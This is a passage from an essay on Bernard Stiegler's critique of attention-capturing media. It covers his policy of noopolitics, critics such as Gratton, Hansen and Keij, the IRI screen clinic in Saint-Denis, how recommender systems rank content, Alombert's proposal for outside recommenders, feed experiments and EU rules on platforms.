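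A randomised trial by Noah Castelo and colleagues, *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (2025), gives stronger evidence about cause. They randomly assigned 467 people to have mobile internet blocked on their phones for either the first or the second two weeks of a month. Participants could still call, text and use the internet on a computer. Their sustained attention, measured by a computer test, improved during the block. They knew when their phones were restricted, so some may have tried harder on the test, but because they were assigned at random, the improvement is hard to attribute to attentive people choosing to give up the internet.

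This is better evidence that a technology can weaken attention than anything Stiegler cited. It also counts against his claim that the damage is permanent, since there was some improvement after two weeks. But the participants were mostly adults, and a young child's attention may not recover in the same way. Murray and colleagues call for trials that reduce heavy viewing among preschool children, and note that such trials are scarce and hard to run.

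## The policy of care and its use in debates on recommender systems

Stiegler wanted governments to answer psychopower with noopolitics (from the Greek *nous*, meaning mind), a policy of turning the technologies that capture attention into means of forming minds. In *From Psychopower to Neuropower*, an essay written some years after the book, he compares teachers, who cultivate a pupil's brain with books and other stored memories, to gardeners, who work the soil with seeds and tools. He feared that marketing would produce "a monoculture of brains" and wanted public authorities to prevent it.

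### School, economy and media design

In the book, Stiegler argues that families, schools and cultural institutions should again be responsible for forming attention. In a later passage that Fitzpatrick quotes, he added universities, whose mission is "to reconstruct deep attention". These institutions would need an economy that does not undermine their work, so Stiegler called for a European economy that favours long-term investment over quick sales.

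Stiegler also wanted engineers to redesign digital media, and he explained why in a dispute with Nicholas Carr, an American writer who argues that the internet weakens memory and concentration. Stiegler found much of Carr's evidence convincing but called his conclusion "profoundly wrong", because it leaves people with nothing to do except regret the change. The deep reading Carr defends also depends on a technology, the alphabet, which Socrates distrusted. People learned to use writing well, and Stiegler thought they could do the same with digital media. According to *Another Social Network is Possible!* (Halpin and Lovink, 2022), he soon turned to designing alternative social networks, which few other intellectuals did.

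The comparison with writing gives only some reason for hope, because recommender systems are often designed to keep people using them, and the alphabet was not.

Noopolitics is vague as policy. Stiegler says who should act and in what spirit, but the essay contains no draft law, budget or timetable. An education minister who agreed with all of it would still have to decide how many hours pupils should spend reading, whether to allow phones in school, and what to cut to pay for smaller classes.

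### Whose maturity?

Gratton reads Stiegler's programme as a return to the institutions of France's Third Republic (1870–1940), with bourgeois families and schools centred on reading. He wonders who in those families would look after the children once their devices were gone. He also thinks Stiegler should have hesitated to cite Jules Ferry so generously on maturity, since Ferry used the same idea to justify colonial rule, and his schools praised universal rights but treated them as belonging only to the French. Gratton finds it ominous that Stiegler calls for a new European unity while describing the public as lazy and immature, because nineteenth-century racial theorists used similar language.

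Ferry's colonialism exposes a gap in the policy, because a school can train pupils to concentrate for hours and still teach them contempt for other peoples. Forming attention therefore cannot be the only test of a good institution. This history does not discredit free secular schools, and Gratton accepts that one can defend republican ideals apart from it.

Gratton's objection that Stiegler never asks the young what they think also applies to his policy of care. Stiegler took from Kant the warning that guardians like to keep people immature, and he cast the media as the new guardians. But his policy needs guardians too, and Gratton complains that Stiegler never considers who they should be. The answer is fairly easy for a child of three, but much harder for a sixteen-year-old who has political opinions and organises a school strike through the apps Stiegler distrusts.

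*Immature Adults and Playing Children* (Keij, 2020) identifies another difficulty with the ideal of maturity. Stiegler condemns modern society for keeping adults childish, and so treats childhood as a condition to leave behind. Elsewhere he values childhood and wants some of it to last, as when he traces art and science to the imagination that children use in games. Keij thinks Stiegler never resolved this tension. Keij proposes that prolonging childhood is necessary because adults need some of it to think at all, but risky because too much can prevent them from ever growing up. He uses this idea to correct what he calls Stiegler's "radically conservative" views on education.

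Stiegler died two months before the article appeared, so he could not reply. He might have said that maturity, in Kant's sense, means thinking without a guardian, and that a playful adult can do this. That would remove the contradiction but weaken his case against the media, because if childishness in adults is sometimes good, he would need a way to distinguish the play that a games company sells from the play that leads to science.

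### The experiment in Plaine Commune

Stiegler tried to put his ideas into practice in Plaine Commune, a group of nine towns north of Paris that includes Saint-Denis. His partners included the Institut de recherche et d'innovation (IRI), which he directed at the Pompidou Centre. IRI's *Synthèse de l'enquête* (2016) summarises a first round of interviews in the area, held from February to June 2016 to prepare for a "contributive learning territory". Stiegler told Solidarum that he could not define such a territory precisely, because researchers, local organisations and above all residents were still trying to build one.

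The project had government support. In May 2016 Emmanuel Macron, then a minister, asked the president of Plaine Commune to run a pilot with IRI. The research ministry temporarily paid for a team of prospective doctoral students. According to IRI's *Rapport d'activités 2017* (2018), there was no public money for their theses, and the research continued in 2018 under other projects.

The work with families on screens, which IRI called the *Clinique contributive* (contributive clinic), took place mainly at a public health centre for mothers and young children in Saint-Denis. Marie-Claude Bossière, the child psychiatrist who helped lead it, described its method in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire in March 2023. Staff, parents and researchers first studied together how young children develop, how addiction works and how apps hold attention. They then invited other residents to work out what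 could replace screens at home. Some parents became "ambassadors" to other families, and one spoke at the training sessions about the struggle to win back a child who had spent too long in front of screens.

Stiegler also wanted to pay people for such work. Under his plan for a "contributive income", parents would be paid while they learned, and would renew their right to the income by taking occasional jobs that used their knowledge, such as advising a town council. IRI's *Rapport d'activités 2025* still describes this income for parents as something that should exist. The first payments, in a local currency, came only in 2025, notably for cooking workshops. The scheme then stopped because funding linked to the 2024 Olympics ended, so the economic part of the policy was hardly tested.

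Bossière wrote in 2023 that a book on the clinic's data and results was still in preparation. The available figures come from a later programme, *Raisonnons nos écrans*, which IRI and the city ran from 2022 to 2025 with support from the French government's agency against drugs and addiction. It trained 55 early-childhood professionals and 34 parents over six cycles of nine sessions each. Before the training, 65 per cent of the health professionals and 80 per cent of the families said they did not know enough to deal with the subject of screens. Afterwards, 90 per cent of all participants felt sufficiently equipped. They also reported less screen time and more consistent rules at home.

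These answers are encouraging, but they concern only confidence. IRI gives no figures for similar parents who did not attend, and people who attend nine sessions probably cared about the subject already. It also reports no test of the children's attention, though their attention was the reason for the effort.

The programme is a better reply to Gratton. Its organisers treated parents as having knowledge to contribute and tried not to make them feel guilty. Parents also joined staff and researchers in writing Ville de Saint-Denis' *Bien grandir dans un monde d'écrans* (2024), a guide that mentions what screens offer before turning to their dangers. Parents who had taken the course founded an association that works in French, Arabic and English and has a separate section for children and adolescents, whereas Stiegler's book gave the young no such place.

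### From the channel to the feed

The book's main example was television, but children now see much of what they watch through a recommender system, software that selects and ranks items for each user. The system first gathers a set of candidates, such as recent posts from friends and videos that similar users watched. For each candidate, a statistical model uses records of past behaviour to estimate how likely this user is to like it, comment on it or watch it to the end. The company gives each action a weight. The software multiplies each probability by its weight, adds the results and puts the highest total at the top:

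score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

Suppose a woman has a 20 per cent chance of liking her sister's holiday photograph and a 1 per cent chance of commenting on it. She has a 5 per cent chance of liking a furious post about a cycle lane and a 6 per cent chance of commenting on it. If a like and a comment each count as 1, the photograph ranks higher, with a score of 0.21 to the post's 0.11. If the company decides that a comment is worth 15 likes, the post ranks higher, with 0.95 to the photograph's 0.35. Her tastes are the same in both cases. The company records whatever she does next and uses it in the next ranking.

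Alombert writes in *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives* that TikTok ranks videos mainly by how long a user spends on them and how well they bring that user back to the app.

| Part of psychopower | Broadcast television | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Selling attention to advertisers | Yes, as an audience for a programme | Yes, user by user |
| Measuring attention | Ratings, from samples of viewers | A record of each pause and click |
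| Giving everyone the same memories | Yes, among those who watch the same channel | Much less, because feeds differ |
| Anticipating what people want | For broad groups | For each user, with constant updates |

The commercial motive applies completely to recommender systems, and the means of serving it have improved. The synchronisation that Stiegler described applies poorly, because two classmates with separate feeds may not have seen a single video in common.

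Stiegler's later work gives a different explanation of how people become more alike. According to Alombert's summary in *Panser les écrans et les esprits* (2024), Stiegler argues in *La Société automatique* (2015) that predictive algorithms act on protentions, or expectations. They calculate what a user is likely to want and supply it before the user has formed a wish of their own. Because the calculation draws on what many people do, users who follow it drift towards average behaviour.

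Stiegler had already made a similar argument about Google's search engine, which ranks pages partly by the links between them. People visit the top pages, which strengthens their lead, and he compared this to television ratings. He conceded in a note that the logic was not quite the same, since most people do not build a web page to rank first.

The argument about averages is plausible for popular content and weaker for everything else. A lute player can open an app and find lessons that no national broadcaster would show. A feed can therefore make tastes narrower or more varied, and researchers need to measure which happens.

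Stiegler's claim about expectations is stronger. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, he distinguishes analysis, which people can delegate to a machine, from interpretation, which means deciding between the possibilities that analysis opens up. A machine can sort ten thousand videos by subject, but deciding that one of them is worth an evening is interpretation, and with autoplay a user can go for hours without doing it. Television viewers also let a schedule decide for them, but the schedule did not change when they hesitated.

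Stiegler took part of this account from Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns, who coined the term "algorithmic governmentality". *Bernard Stiegler on Algorithmic Governmentality* (Crogan, 2019) explains that they thought automated systems working in real time differ significantly from older uses of statistics. A ministry that counted births learned about a population and acted months later, whereas a feed can respond to one person within seconds. Stiegler also predicted that digital networks would combine with brain research to produce "neuropower". Feeds have not needed brain research, since they hold people's attention using only records of their behaviour.

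### Hansen's objection

Mark Hansen, an American media theorist who admires Stiegler, doubts that a theory built on conscious experience can explain such systems. In *Technics beyond the temporal object* (2012), he argues that digital media also work below consciousness, and that Stiegler recognises this but still considers only their effects on conscious experience. In *The Operational Present of Sensibility* (2016), he describes computation whose content humans cannot perceive at all.

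Each is right about a different part of a feed. A person watches the video from beginning to end, so Stiegler's terms fit it as well as they fit a television programme. But the user never perceives the probabilities or weights behind the ranking and has no memory of them, so they cannot be retentions in Husserl's sense. Stiegler could call the stored clicks tertiary retentions, since they are memory outside the mind, as a diary is. But a diary's owner can read it, while users seldom see the data that shape their feed.

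If the objection is right and part of the hold on users lies in calculations they cannot perceive, teaching them to concentrate will not weaken that part. In a later essay, Hansen asks whether Stiegler's appeal to desire is a workable remedy for the capture of "available brain time" or belongs to an earlier period of culture. But he agrees with Stiegler that any solution must use technology differently rather than turn away from it.

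### Letting citizens choose the ranking

Anne Alombert, a philosopher at the University of Paris 8 who wrote a book with Stiegler and others in 2020, makes a proposal of this kind. In her 2024 note for the Conseil national du numérique, France's digital advisory council, she uses Stiegler's vocabulary of contribution without naming him and cites Patrick Le Lay's remark about brain time. When she wrote it, a former education minister had suggested rationing internet data, and a town in Seine-et-Marne had voted to restrict screens in public places. She accepts that limits on users can sometimes help, but she thinks a democracy should first limit the power of the platforms.

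She proposes that citizens take part in recommendation. Her main example is Tournesol, an association that runs a platform where people rate videos on qualities such as reliability and the importance of the subject. Its algorithm recommends videos from these ratings, so a careful lecture with few views can rank above a popular stunt. Newspapers, universities or groups of jazz musicians could run their own systems, and users could pick one as they pick a newspaper, knowing who was recommending what and why.

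Alombert also calls for "unbundling", since none of this would matter much if the large platforms kept control of their feeds. The law would oblige a network such as TikTok to let outside organisations provide some of its functions, including recommendation. A user would keep the same account and contacts but could have a different organisation rank the videos. Her precedent is the telephone network, where France Télécom had to open its copper lines to competitors. Platforms might receive compensation, as telephone companies do.

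Alombert's proposal is much more specific than anything in Stiegler's essay on noopolitics. It also answers Hansen, because it gives people some control over the ranking. But outside recommenders would compete for users, and the one that held their attention longest might well win. Alombert sees this risk and wants governments to penalise business models built on extracting data and attention, and to support recommenders that serve the public interest. Her proposal also depends on people rating videos without pay and on users changing a default setting. It suits adults better than the children Stiegler wrote about, since a seven-year-old cannot sensibly choose between ranking systems.

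### What happens when the ranking changes

Two studies test parts of this argument. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 American election. They randomly assigned 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users to spend three months with either their usual feed or a chronological feed that showed the newest posts first. On Facebook, people with the usual feed spent 73 per cent more time per day than the average American user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more than the average, or about a fifth less time than the group with the usual feed.

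Ranking therefore does keep people on a platform, as Stiegler and Alombert suppose. But Instagram users switched to a chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so changing one platform may move attention to another. The chronological feed also showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources, though fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, and it did not measurably change their political attitudes. Meta's emergency measures against misinformation around the election may have made the usual feed look better than it normally was.

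Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) came closer to Alombert's proposal in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they asked 806 Twitter users to judge posts from their ranked feed and from a chronological one. Among political posts, 62 per cent in the ranked feed expressed anger, against 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked. When the researchers re-ranked the posts by how much users said they valued them, anger and hostility fell, but partly because people were shown fewer posts from the other political side.

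That result supports ranking by considered judgement, but it also shows a drawback. If readers of *Le Figaro* and *L'Humanité* each choose their own paper's recommender, both groups may have calmer feeds but hear less from each other. Neither study tested outside recommenders on a large platform or measured whether users could concentrate better afterwards.

### European rules

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms, gives users a small part of what Alombert wants. Platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer at least one version of their recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. But the platforms design that version themselves, and the Act does not require them to allow outside recommenders.

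The European Parliament called for action against addictive design in December 2023. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, and in February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that features including infinite scroll, autoplay and the recommender system broke the Digital Services Act. The company can respond before any final decision.

Age limits apply to users rather than platforms. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media, or 13 with parental consent. France had passed a law in 2023 requiring parental consent for users under 15, but a conflict with European law kept it from taking effect. In January 2026 the National Assembly voted to ban social media for children under 15. Such a ban doesn't change how platforms rank content for everyone old enough to use them, which is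 why Alombert would deal with the platforms first.

These measures come from consumer protection and concern for children's safety, not from Stiegler's theory. The same is true of a French order of June 2025 that forbids screens for children under three in nurseries and other childcare. IRI writes that the order confirms in retrospect the direction its clinic had taken, which does not imply that the clinic influenced the order. The order binds childcare staff rather than parents, and IRI had set up its workshops in the belief that simply telling parents what to do does not change how they behave.
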